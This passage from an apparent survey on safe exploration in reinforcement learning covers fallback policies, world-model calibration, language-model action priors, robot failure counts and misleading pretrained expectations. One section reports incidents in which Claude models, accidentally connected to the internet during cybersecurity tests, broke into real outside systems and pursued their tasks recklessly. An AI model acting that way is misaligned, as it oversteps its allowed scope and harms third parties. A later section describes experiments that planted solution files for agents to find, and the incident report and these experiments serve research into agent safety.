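A policy can seem safe in a simulator and be dangerous in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes policies for a race car and a four-legged robot trained with ordinary domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics. The policies stayed within the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. One reason is that domain randomization limits unsafe behavior only on average across many simulated worlds, and the real world may be worse than average.

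SPiDR, the method they propose, adds a penalty wherever different versions of the simulator predict different outcomes. Policies trained this way stayed within the budget on both real machines. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling, whereas with a rival method designed for robustness it succeeded in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the fallback policies for their simulated tasks, so SOOPER's good results on those tasks depend partly on how carefully they prepared these policies.

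If the fallback policy had been unsafe, the switching rule could not have made up for it. Suppose the budget is 1.0 and the simulator puts the fallback policy's cost at 0.6, when it is really 1.5. If SOOPER's world model makes the same mistake, the agent might incur a cost of 0.3 while exploring and then switch to a policy that adds another 1.5. If the world model has learned the true cost, the rule rejects every new action from the start, but the agent still incurs a cost of 1.5 by following the fallback policy.

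*RECREG* (2026) trains a fallback policy alongside the task policy, so it doesn't need a ready-made one. However, its guarantee assumes that the fallback policy can keep the agent safe from every starting state, which is hardest to ensure at the beginning of training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe exploration generally makes no sense without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe in a completely unknown environment.

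### When the uncertainty is wrong

Calibration is probably the harder condition to meet, since the agent has to estimate how wrong it might be about situations it has never seen. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the calibration of a published world model for a four-legged robot. The model's networks ranked predictions well by reliability (a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, or two seconds), but they greatly underestimated the size of the errors. The true value should fall within one σ of the prediction about 68% of the time, but it did so only 16% of the time one step ahead and 4.6% over 100 steps.

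An error like this could make the switching rule fail. To match the actual one-step errors, σ would have to be 6.6 times as large. If the correct penalty for the unfamiliar action in the table is 0.3, a model that underestimates σ by that factor would add only about 0.05. The total would be 0.85 instead of 1.1, so the agent would take the action.

Increasing λ would not fully solve the problem, because the necessary factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. Singh also tried a separate correction for each prediction length. This fixed the typical errors, but large errors, which are the most likely to be catastrophic, remained too common. Over 100 steps, only 84% of true values fell within two σ, instead of the expected 95%.

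Singh studied one robot with one way of walking and didn't train a policy, so the study can't show how many accidents the flaw would cause. The networks in this model also share 89% of their parameters, which makes them more likely to make similar predictions when they are wrong. Networks that Singh trained separately did better, though they were still overconfident.

World models that work from images can fail in a different way. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used design on four simulated tasks. When the model started in an unfamiliar state, its imagined future tended to drift back towards familiar states, even though the real environment did not. The networks then agreed with one another again, so the measured uncertainty fell while the error remained large. The model also sometimes predicted too much reward. SOOPER adds up uncertainty along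 this kind of imagined future, so it would be vulnerable if it used such a model. In its test with images, it used a different design and stayed within the budget.

Planning makes such flaws more dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy can exploit a learned model's blind spots, just as RL can exploit a simulator's flaws. In SOOPER, the planner and the switching rule rely on the same world model, so a mistake that makes a dangerous route look attractive may also make it look safe. A model that is accurate on average can still make such mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can be well calibrated overall but not in rare, safety-critical situations.

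Even small errors can add up over a long episode. *ProSh* (2025) derives how far the guarantee of a similar method loosens when its estimate of the backup policy's cost is off by Δ:

possible excess over the budget = γΔ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 allows an excess of 0.99, which would almost double a budget of 1.0.

Imperfect uncertainty estimates still seem to be much better than none. Vignola and colleagues tested agents that relied only on their world models' average predictions. These agents exceeded the budget on two simulated tasks, and a real race car that ignored uncertainty in a similar way incurred higher costs during training. The team's method, which draws several plausible versions of the environment and requires each new policy to be safe in all of them, stayed within the budget in the same tests. The team considers penalties like SOOPER's too conservative,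 whereas Singh's results suggest that a penalty based on σ may be far too small. Both can be right, because the penalty's size depends on λ as well as σ. As *UNIQ* (2026) observes, the scale of σ varies from task to task, so engineers can't assume that a λ that worked for one robot will suit another.

Too much uncertainty is also a problem. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the agent had too little data, so many possible environments remained that no shield could meet the required level of safety. Such an agent has to gather more data safely, get help from a mentor or not act at all.

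### Infants who refuse or back down

An infant at the edge of a drop also has cautious options. Refusing to go down is safe but makes no progress, like the braking policy in the experiments by Wendl and colleagues. Backing down feet first is more like a good fallback policy, because it still gets the infant to the bottom, though more slowly than walking.

A learner with a safe option also needs to know when to use it. The novice walkers in Karasik and colleagues' study could have stayed where they were, yet they often stepped over the edge. In SOOPER's terms, they had a fallback policy but lacked a reliable rule for switching to it. They may have been overconfident about a new way of moving, much as a badly calibrated world model is in unfamiliar situations.

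Experienced walkers switched much more reliably. A toddler who has backed down a step can also stand up at the bottom and carry on walking, whereas in SOOPER's proof the fallback policy stays in control until the episode ends and someone resets the agent. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an important unsolved problem. A robot that couldn't be reset would need to know both when to start being cautious and when it is safe to stop.

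## Pretrained models that propose actions to a learning agent

A fallback policy protects an agent by overriding actions that look too risky. Pretrained knowledge can help earlier, by making the agent less likely to try such actions. For example, a language model trained on ordinary text should give a very low probability to putting a metal spoon in a microwave. An RL agent that starts from the model's probabilities will rarely try it, even if nobody has told the agent that doing so is dangerous.

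### How a prior becomes a policy

An action prior is the set of probabilities that a pretrained model gives to the available actions before the agent has seen any reward. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) obtain one by describing the situation to a language model in words. The model writes a reply, which a simple rule converts into one of the allowed actions. The prior, p(a|s), is the probability that this process produces action a in situation s.

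The agent combines the prior with what it learns from rewards:

π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each action's figure by the total for all actions gives its probability. Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a. The number β determines how much weight these estimates get relative to the prior. The policy stays close to the prior if β is large, while the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate if β is small.

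This policy is the one that maximises

expected Q − β × (divergence of the policy from the prior)

where the divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In effect, β is the price of departing from the prior. The model of inherited preferences by Lindström and colleagues has the same form. When β is 1, an inherited preference of −3 has the same effect as dividing an action's prior probability by about 20 before rescaling.

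### Rare actions that are deadly or necessary

Suppose that an action has a prior probability of 0.001 in every situation, and that the agent has not yet learned anything that would change this. The chance that it takes the action at least once in 100 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

An agent choosing at random among four actions would almost certainly take any given one within 100 steps, since its chance of avoiding that action for that long is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

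If the action is lethal, the prior therefore gives the agent about a 90% chance of surviving those 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps the chance of taking the action rises to 63%. If the action is instead the only way forward, such as pushing on a bookcase that conceals a door, the agent will take 1,000 steps on average to try it, compared with four for the random agent.

A model trained to predict text or behaviour gives a low probability to whatever is rare in its training data. People may avoid an action because it is deadly or because it is seldom useful, and the formula treats both cases alike.

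The protection also depends on β. If the agent has never taken the lethal action and overestimates its value by 1 point relative to the other actions, the error raises the action's probability from 0.1% to about 0.3% when β = 1, and to 96% when β = 0.1. An agent ordinarily corrects such an error by trying the action, but here that would kill it.

In practice, Yan and colleagues draw only five proposals from the language model at each step, and the agent chooses among them according to its reward estimates. An action with a prior probability of 0.001 appears among the five about 0.5% of the time, so the agent can't take it more often than that, however high its estimated reward. This limits the damage from a bad estimate and the benefit from a good one equally. As the number of proposals grows, the agent's choices approach those given by the formula.

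### How coverage affects the search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a general result about necessary but unlikely actions. They study a language model that answers prompts and improves through reward. Their measure of the prior is the coverage coefficient,

C = largest value of π*(y|x) / p(y|x)

where x is a prompt, y is a response, p is the pretrained model, and π* is the best policy once the price of departing from p is included. A low C means good coverage. Suppose that the rare response earns 1 point and all others earn nothing. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the rare response about 96% of the time, so C is about 960. With β = 1, departing from the prior costs so much that the best policy hardly uses the rare response, and C is only 2.7.

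The theorem applies to algorithms that can find responses only by sampling from the pretrained model or adjusted versions of it. To learn a nearly optimal policy, such an algorithm must either collect rewards for a large share of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to C, up to a limit that depends on β and the problem's complexity. In the proof, one good response is hidden among many others. The algorithm can search through adjusted versions of the model, which takes exponentially longer as the number of dimensions grows, or keep sampling from the original model until it finds the response.

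Poor coverage therefore necessarily increases computing time, but it doesn't have to increase the number of trials. A common training method that obtains a reward for every response it samples may also need about C rewards. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that samples many responses but obtains rewards for only some of them, so the number of rewards it needs hardly depends on C.

The difference matters to a learner in danger because a response it generates and discards can't hurt it. However, part of the algorithm requests rewards for the responses that differ most from those it has already tested. That is sensible for a language model, since a bad answer to one prompt doesn't stop it from answering the next. A robot that chose its few trials the same way would seek out unfamiliar actions, some of which might be irreversible.

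### A shorter list of actions

Yan and colleagues tested their method on text games. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, and can have up to 50 possible actions at a step. Standard RL agents struggled to get started, while an agent choosing from the language model's five proposals learned successfully.

The language model also performed worse without the agent. On ALFWorld tasks seen in training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.19 when it proposed one action per step. When the agent used its learned reward estimates to choose among five proposals, the score rose to 0.62, and with ten it rose to 0.77. With fifteen, it fell to 0.65, perhaps because longer lists include actions for which the agent's estimates are unreliable.

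With the language model, learning to make a salad in a cooking game took at least 90% less data. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough, whereas the standard method still failed with 12,000. But the agent learned this task entirely from recordings, so needing less data did not spare it any errors of its own. The paper's experiments measured reward and the amount of data, not harmful errors. In Frozen Lake, another of the games, falling into a hole ends the attempt, so counting falls would have tested protection directly.

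### Guiding a search inside a world model

A language model may know what people usually do without knowing what an action will lead to in a particular environment. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, call this the prior–dynamics mismatch. They leave prediction to a learned world model, which the agent uses to imagine the results of many sequences of actions before it acts. The language model only influences where this search begins. For each possible first action, the search starts from the probability

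(1 − α) × P_world(a) + α × P_language(a)

where P_world comes from the world model's own policy, P_language comes from the language model, and α is 0.5 during training. Later steps of the search take place in the world model's internal numbers, which have no description in words, so the language model plays no part in them.

Averaging the two probabilities protects the agent less than multiplying by a prior. If the world model's policy gives a lethal action a 25% probability and the language model gives it zero, the search starts with a probability of 12.5%. The agent will then avoid the action only if its world model predicts a bad result. But the language model can't rule out a necessary action by mistake, because the world model's half of the probability remains.

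The experiments used a small language model with 3 billion parameters. It wrote a neutral description of the situation before assigning probabilities to actions, to keep it from choosing an action first and justifying it afterwards. The world model's estimates were also used to train the language model, so the prior gradually adapted to each game.

Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, the same kind of agent without a language model, on four text adventures. PriorZero reached high scores much sooner in *Acorncourt* and *Omniquest*, where rewards are rare or depend on combining objects in the right order. In *Detective*, UniZero did well early on, but PriorZero eventually overtook it. PriorZero also ended with a higher score in *Zork1*, which can take over 300 steps with more than 50 possible actions at each. Each comparison used only three runs. The results are evidence of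 faster and better learning, but they don't show whether the agents made fewer fatal moves while learning.

### Sampling actions and sampling possible worlds

Asking a large language model for advice at every step is slow, so Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, store the model's answers and reuse them in similar situations. Their agent uses the same formula as before, but β falls from 0.8 towards about 0.16 as the share of situations with a stored answer rises to 80%, so the agent relies more on its own reward estimates.

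On four text tasks, the agent succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 69% to 75% for a language model acting directly. Storing answers cut the number of queries the agent needed by about three quarters. On four simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, it earned slightly less reward than two standard RL algorithms that used no language model. An action prior evidently helps less when success depends on fine control of movement, which is hard to put into words.

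Stored advice is risky near a sharp edge, where two situations can look alike but need opposite actions. Shihab and colleagues interpret their error bound as allowing larger errors in situations that the agent rarely visits. This is reasonable for average reward, but a careful agent rarely visits dangerous situations, so the errors might be largest where they matter most. The experiments measured success, reward and compute use, but did not test whether this happens.

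*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses language models to sample hypotheses about the environment instead of actions. The agent keeps a written summary of what it knows and doesn't know about its environment. Before each episode, one language model uses the summary to write a single plausible account of how the environment works. A second chooses the actions that would be best if that account were true, and after the episode a third updates the summary. In the word game Wordle, for instance, the account is a guess at the hidden word.

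This method, called posterior sampling, explores efficiently because the agent's accounts of an environment vary when it understands the environment poorly, and acting on them reveals which are wrong. In a task where actions had random results, the agent kept losing reward at a steady rate with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini it learned about as well as the classic version of the algorithm. Performance still got worse in larger versions of the task.

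These tests measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. Posterior sampling can have low regret and still be unsafe for a learner with one life. If an agent gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing, and crossing is the best plan on a sound bridge, the agent will cross in about 90% of episodes because in those episodes it acts as though the bridge were certainly sound.

### Consulting a language model only when uncertain

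*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model much like the mentors in Plaut and colleagues' mathematical work. An RL agent normally chooses its own actions. At each step, its network evaluates the situation 100 times, with a random 20% of its units switched off each time. If the evaluations don't favor any action strongly enough or differ too much from one another, the agent consults the language model, which can confirm or replace the agent's intended action.

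The test was Frozen Lake, with maps that had holes in different places. On new maps of the same size as those in training, the language model brought no real improvement. On 8 × 8 maps, the agent reached the goal 79% of the time alone and 79% with the largest model, while one smaller model reduced this to 71%. The researchers then took agents trained on 8 × 8 maps and put them on smaller ones:

| How often the agent reached the goal | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 | 7 × 7 |
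|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent alone | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| With a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 37% | 23% | 11% | 10% |
| With a 7-billion-parameter model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a 32-billion-parameter model | 95% | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| With a 72-billion-parameter model | 95% | 86% | 75% | 68% |

The two largest models made a big difference, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether the agent can tell when to ask, because on the smaller maps it consulted the language model at every step. The language model also received a list of what lay one and two squares away in each direction, including any holes, and instructions to prefer safe moves towards the goal, so it didn't have to know that holes are dangerous.

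Monteiro and colleagues report reward and the length of attempts but not how often the agent fell, which can be roughly estimated from the lengths. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole or runs out of time. On 4 × 4 maps, the agent alone never reached the goal and its attempts averaged 47 steps out of a possible 100, so it must have fallen in more than half of them. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it failed in only 5% of attempts, so it fell in at most 5%. This is indirect evidence that a language model can prevent harmful errors in an unfamiliar setting, at least when someone describes the hazards to it.

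The lengths of the attempts also show why reward is a poor measure of safety. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the agent never succeeded, but every attempt lasted 61 steps, so it apparently got stuck each time without falling. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it succeeded 37% of the time, but its attempts averaged only seven steps, so nearly all its failures must have been falls. An agent with one life would therefore have been safer with the larger model, even though the agent earned more reward with the smaller one.

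### Failures while a robot learns

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that count harmful errors during learning. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) counted failures that would require a person to step in, such as pushing an object out of reach or hitting something fragile. A robot arm first learned each task from demonstrations and then improved through RL. One version had only this pretrained task policy. The other, called FARL, also had a recovery policy, as in the work by Thananjeyan and colleagues, and a world model that predicted failures a few steps ahead. The researchers trained the recovery policy and world model in advance and kept them fixed while the arm practised.

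In simulation, FARL reduced the number of episodes with a failure by an average of 43.6% across four tasks. On a real arm, with 50 practice episodes for each of three tasks, it reduced failures by 73.1%. These results are good evidence that pretrained knowledge of failure can prevent harmful errors during learning. The real arm's reward still rose by an average of 11.3% with practice, compared with about 15% without the protection.

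Knowing how to do the task protected the arm much less. An arm that began with a competent policy still failed often once it started exploring, and even FARL had failures in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task over a million simulated steps. Both versions started with a pretrained task policy, so the experiment doesn't measure how many failures that policy prevented by itself.

FARL also learned about failure from examples of failure. In simulation, the researchers recorded thousands of steps in which a noisy version of the policy went wrong. A person deliberately steered the real arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet, and collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Staging failures is practical when an object only stands in for something fragile, but not when the failure is a fall that would destroy the robot.

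Language models may help fill this gap. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) starts from recordings that contain few or no violations. The method bases a cost function on a language model's knowledge of which states are unsafe, then uses a learned world model to generate imaginary violations for the agent to learn from. The resulting policies violated safety limits less often on a range of simulated tasks. The agent never had to experience the danger, but it depended on the language model to recognise unsafe states.

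A safety filter that starts without prior knowledge offers the least protection at the beginning. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns which actions to rule out while it learns the task. It committed violations more often early in training, when the filter was still inaccurate, and the rate then fell rapidly to almost zero. A learner with only one life needs the most protection at the beginning, and the main attraction of pretraining is that it can provide this.

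### Pretrained models as judges of danger

A pretrained model can also rate how dangerous a situation looks instead of proposing actions. Many constrained RL methods increase the penalty for harm only after the agent has exceeded its safety budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, also increase the penalty when the view from a simulated racing car resembles an approaching crash. They detect this with CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

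On the hardest track, the safety budget was 25 units of collision cost per episode. A standard constrained agent without CLIP ended training with a cost of 55.8 and hardly any reward. Agents that also received reward based on CLIP's scores learned to drive, but their cost was 40.7. Adding the danger signal to the penalty made almost no difference (40.2). Giving less weight to CLIP when its scores were ambiguous reduced the cost to 22.5 over five runs, but also halved the reward, from 63.8 to 31.8. These figures were measured at the end of training, so they don't include earlier collisions.

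In tests on unfamiliar roads with dense traffic, the method reduced the catastrophe rate from 41% to 26%. Tetteh and Fleming define a catastrophe as an episode whose cost is more than four times the budget, and the agent survives these episodes. The reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 26 percentage points. The method didn't help on easier or harder versions of the same roads, and replacing CLIP with a model about 80 times larger didn't help either.

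Other driving experiments did track collisions during training. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that the collision rate of its agent, which learned with guidance from a vision-language model, gradually fell to between 0.15 and 0.20. Two agents whose rewards came from code written by language models kept colliding throughout training, at rates of 0.77 and 0.93. Another agent, which used a vision-language model for its rewards, had a collision rate of only 0.06, but only because it barely moved. Pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee fewer collisions, and a low collision rate means little unless the agent also covers some distance.

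### Robot foundation models

Robot foundation models are large networks pretrained on images, text and robot demonstrations. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements. Engineers can then improve them with RL. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, found that researchers had mostly done this RL in simulation, partly because exploring with a real robot could be unsafe. This work may therefore offer little evidence about whether pretraining prevents accidents with real robots.

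Researchers who do use real robots may not count accidents. *FORCE* (2026) describes RL on a real robot arm, starting from pretrained models, and compares results by success rate and number of steps. Those figures can show that the robot became better and quicker at its tasks, but not how often it hit something while learning.

A robot policy can have a high success rate and still often behave unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated robots for problems such as pressing too hard, disturbing nearby objects or hitting themselves. Fifteen policies for tabletop tasks succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. These tests covered policies that had finished training, which one would expect to be safer than policies that are still exploring.

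Training specifically for safety helps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes SafeVLA, which trains these models under a limit on unsafe behaviour. This lowered the total safety penalties they incurred without reducing success. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a further 57% reduction on average across five benchmarks. Its method separates pursuing reward in safe conditions from recovering near unsafe ones, and uses a vision-language model to score the safety of what the robot sees, so people don't have to label every step. Both methods start from pretrained models, so these results measure the effect of safety training, not pretraining. *Physical AI* adds that robots still need protection while they act, because even a policy trained under such a limit may propose unsafe actions.

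A direct test of pretraining would again compare learners that differ only in their prior knowledge. The available experiments come close to this, but most vary the safety method, the reward or the source of advice instead.

### Why RL still lacks a general prior

Language models are convenient priors because they already exist, but nobody designed them to represent the range of environments an agent might face. Zighem and Vie (2026) argue in *Position* that RL still has no prior that makes pretraining useful across arbitrary environments. Existing pretrained agents mostly learn from hand-picked families of tasks and adapt only to similar ones. They argue that using a language model to propose actions or rewards shifts the problem without solving it, partly because running the model for every sample takes too much compute for large-scale pretraining.

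Zighem and Vie propose generating artificial environments instead. Researchers have already done something similar with tables of data, pretraining a network on artificial tables so that it can classify entries in a real one without further training. Zighem and Vie generated small random environments with up to a few dozen states and two to four actions, calculated the best policy for each, and trained a network to recover that policy from limited experience. The network's input is a table that lists, for each action in each state, how often the agent has tried it, the average reward and where it led. The table stays the same size however long the agent has been learning.

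On a slippery version of Frozen Lake that it had not seen in training, the network typically needed 27 episodes to learn a stable policy, compared with 46 for an efficient exploration algorithm and 1,014 for Q-learning, a basic RL method. On a 5 × 5 grid without holes, the figures were 6, 53 and 1,205. Faster learning leaves less time for falls, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, and 27 episodes would be far too many for an agent that couldn't survive a fall.

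The network also cannot recognise a hole in advance. Its table contains no descriptions of states, so an unvisited hole looks the same as unvisited safe ice. Zighem and Vie suggest adding descriptions so that the network can generalise between similar states. Even then, nothing in a random environment makes deep water worse than a puddle, so an agent would have to learn this from text, video or its own experience.

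## Where pretrained expectations mislead in unfamiliar environments

An agent that has learned about deep water from text or video can use that knowledge wherever water behaves as it does in those sources. Where the rules are different, a pretrained expectation can be worse than none. The agent may treat a danger as safe, or avoid something harmless or even necessary because it looks dangerous or pointless. It may also ignore evidence that its expectation is wrong, which prolongs either mistake.

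Treating a danger as safe is the most urgent of these problems for a learner with only one life, because it may die before it can correct the mistake. Needless avoidance keeps the learner alive, but it can last forever, because the learner may never discover that something is safe if it never tries it.

### When a danger looks safe

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make a chemical compound. The agent is good at heating, purifying and analysing samples, but it expects from pretraining that the compound will be stable up to 120 °C. It heats the compound to 100 °C, and the compound decomposes. The agent loses only a sample, but if the compound were explosive, the same mistake could be catastrophic. The adults who played Dubey and colleagues' game with spikes drawn as ice cream faced the same problem, but they could start again.

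Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents.

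The models' expectation came at least partly from their instructions, so misleading pretraining doesn't fully explain the case. It resembles the problem of a mistaken mentor, because the testers had in effect told the models that errors would do little harm, and the models kept acting on this after signs appeared that it was false.

A calculation shows how a strong expectation can outweigh good evidence. Suppose that a model starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something that would be 100 times as likely on a real network. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the network is real by 100:

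1/999 × 100 ≈ 0.1

The probability that the network is real is now about 9%. A model that acts on the more likely explanation will continue, even though a 9% chance of attacking a real organisation is far too high. The calculation is only an illustration, and the real models may have reasoned differently. But it suggests that an agent can update its beliefs correctly and still behave recklessly if it doesn't consider how much harm it would do if wrong.

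### An expectation that the agent never tests

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that needless avoidance can be permanent even in an ideal reasoner. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed as a model of perfect reinforcement learning and that no real computer could run. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

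Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI may never recover from a bad prior, even though it never completely rules out any of these environments. Their proof works for any policy that a computer could follow, however poor, such as always doing nothing. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. If the prior gives this environment enough weight, AIXI will follow the policy for as long as it expects even a small amount of reward from doing so. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

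A simple version has two actions. Staying put earns 0.1 points per step. The agent thinks that leaving has a 95% chance of bringing zero reward forever and a 5% chance of bringing 1 point per step. Leaving is therefore worth an average of 0.05 points per step, so the agent stays. It then earns 0.1 points, just as it would have done whichever possibility was true, so it has learned nothing about leaving:

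new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if leaving is disastrous) / (chance if leaving is good) = 19 × 1 = 19

After a million steps, the odds are still 19 to 1. If leaving was in fact harmless, the agent has earned a tenth of what it could have.

However, the agent would have had the same experience if leaving really had been disastrous, and then its prior would have saved it. The agent can't tell whether its prior is protecting it or needlessly holding it back without trying the action or getting information from elsewhere. Occasional random actions would eventually reveal the truth, but they could also destroy the agent. A mentor could help if the agent's prior implies that the mentor's experience is relevant to its own.

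Leike and Hutter deliberately chose a bad prior, so their proof doesn't show that pretraining produces a similar one. A low prior on a necessary action usually only delays it, because the agent still tries the action occasionally. A dogmatic prior is most likely to be a problem for an agent that always takes the action it considers best and earns just enough reward not to risk anything else.

### How one hidden rule defeats a capable agent

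Wang and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 on a task that required a seemingly pointless action. The agents moved around a grid with two rooms, a locked door and three keys, and had 24 steps to lift a box in the far room. The red key matched the door but never worked. The blue key opened the door in the first 20 episodes and the green key in the next 20, and nobody told the agents about the change.

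In one version of the task, the agents only had to find the right key. In a second, they also had to shut the door behind them and put down the key before they could lift the box. In a third, the key only unlocked the door, and the agents then had to open it with empty hands.

The researchers compared three agents. One relied entirely on its pretrained expectations, and another, WorldEvolver, updated a memory of the environment when its predictions failed. The third was the researchers' own system, EvoBelief, which tests possible rules by experiment. The table gives the success rate in 60 episodes before and 60 after the change of key:

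| | Right key only | Shut the door and empty hands | Unlock, then open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained expectations only | 48%, then 50% | 0%, then 0% | 2%, then 0% |
| WorldEvolver | 20%, then 27% | 0%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% |
| EvoBelief | 83%, then 78% | 62%, then 95% | 78%, then 82% |

Records of individual episodes show how the failures happened. In one, an agent without added memory tried the red key on the door three times, then the others, and opened the door with the blue key on its fourteenth step. It entered the far room and failed to lift the box three times in a row because the door was still open, but it never tried closing it. In the third version, the same kind of agent unlocked the door, saw that it was shut, and spent its remaining steps trying to walk through it.

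Asking the model to predict the result of each action before taking it didn't help. The same pretrained model proposed the actions and predicted their results, so its expectation that the red key would work affected both steps.

The researchers designed the hidden rules to contradict the model's expectations, and 24 steps left little time to discover them by chance. The agent that relied on pretraining couldn't carry anything over between episodes. The near-zero scores show how much a single wrong expectation can affect performance, but they don't measure how often real environments contain such rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also far from the strongest model available when the paper appeared in October 2026.

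### Agents that see the answer and ignore it

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured how agents respond to unexpected information by putting complete solutions to tasks where the agents would come across them. For two sets of programming and computer tasks, they put a file in the agent's working folder with a name that identified it as the solution. For AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars, they added a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

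They tested three models, each with ten attempts at every task, and recorded how often an agent saw the solution and how often it then opened or used it:

| | Saw the solution | Used it in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied computer tasks) | 79–81% of attempts | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In AppWorld, a single command would give the answer to each task. Its help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, but the model used the command in only 0.5%, and its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%.

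The simplest explanation for why agents saw a solution without using it is that they were looking for particular information and took little notice of anything else, not that they suspected a trap or thought using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another language model classify the agents' written reasoning in these cases. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution at all, and the classifier found no case in which an agent rejected it as suspicious. The agents were able to understand the solution, since they used it and succeeded much more often when the researchers put it directly into the instructions or the agent's first reasoning step. However, written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences a model.

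Infants, by contrast, explored a toy more after it seemed to pass through a wall. Agents like these might miss a warning. The experiment didn't test warnings, though, and an agent might respond differently to a notice that a command would delete all its files.

Three changes to the set-up led agents to use the planted solutions more often. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason raised its use of the solutions in Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% of attempts, but made almost no difference in AppWorld. Removing a special file-editing tool, which left the agent with only a basic command line, roughly doubled the use of solutions. Telling agents to explore before acting also increased it, and raised success on the original tasks, without planted solutions, by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

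The paper concludes that encouraging this kind of curiosity also improves ordinary performance. Its results are more mixed, because the editing tool made agents both less curious and more successful. Agents seem to have habits for using a familiar tool that work well as long as nothing unusual happens.

Training could also make agents less attentive. A model fine-tuned only on AppWorld used the solution in 3.7% of attempts there, compared with 6.3% for one fine-tuned on a broader range of tasks. The narrowly trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broadly trained one was slightly more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The researchers tried three kinds of training meant to make agents notice unexpected information, and none worked. They did not test the leading models of the time, so newer and stronger models may do better.

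### When reward training narrows exploration

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* that reinforcement learning can make a model try fewer approaches instead of correcting its wrong expectations, even though the training rewards whatever works. They trained small language models on Frozen Lake, a simple Sudoku, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Mistakes in Sokoban can be irreversible, because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner.

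The researchers chose these games because they were unfamiliar to the models. A Sokoban board in text form is a grid of symbols, and the models predicted these symbols worse than random guessing would have. Two other environments, ALFWorld and a simulated web shop, describe situations in ordinary language, which the models predicted much better.

Chen and colleagues compared the chance of success on one attempt with the chance of at least one success in eight. In the two familiar environments, training improved both. In the unfamiliar ones, the first tended to rise slightly while the second fell, which they call exploration collapse. For example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave these results on Frozen Lake:

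| | One attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| After ordinary RL | 22.1% | 30.7% |
| After learning the environment's rules first, then RL | 70.9% | 75.0% |

After ordinary RL, the eight attempts were evidently much more alike. If the model failed once, it would probably fail again in the same way.

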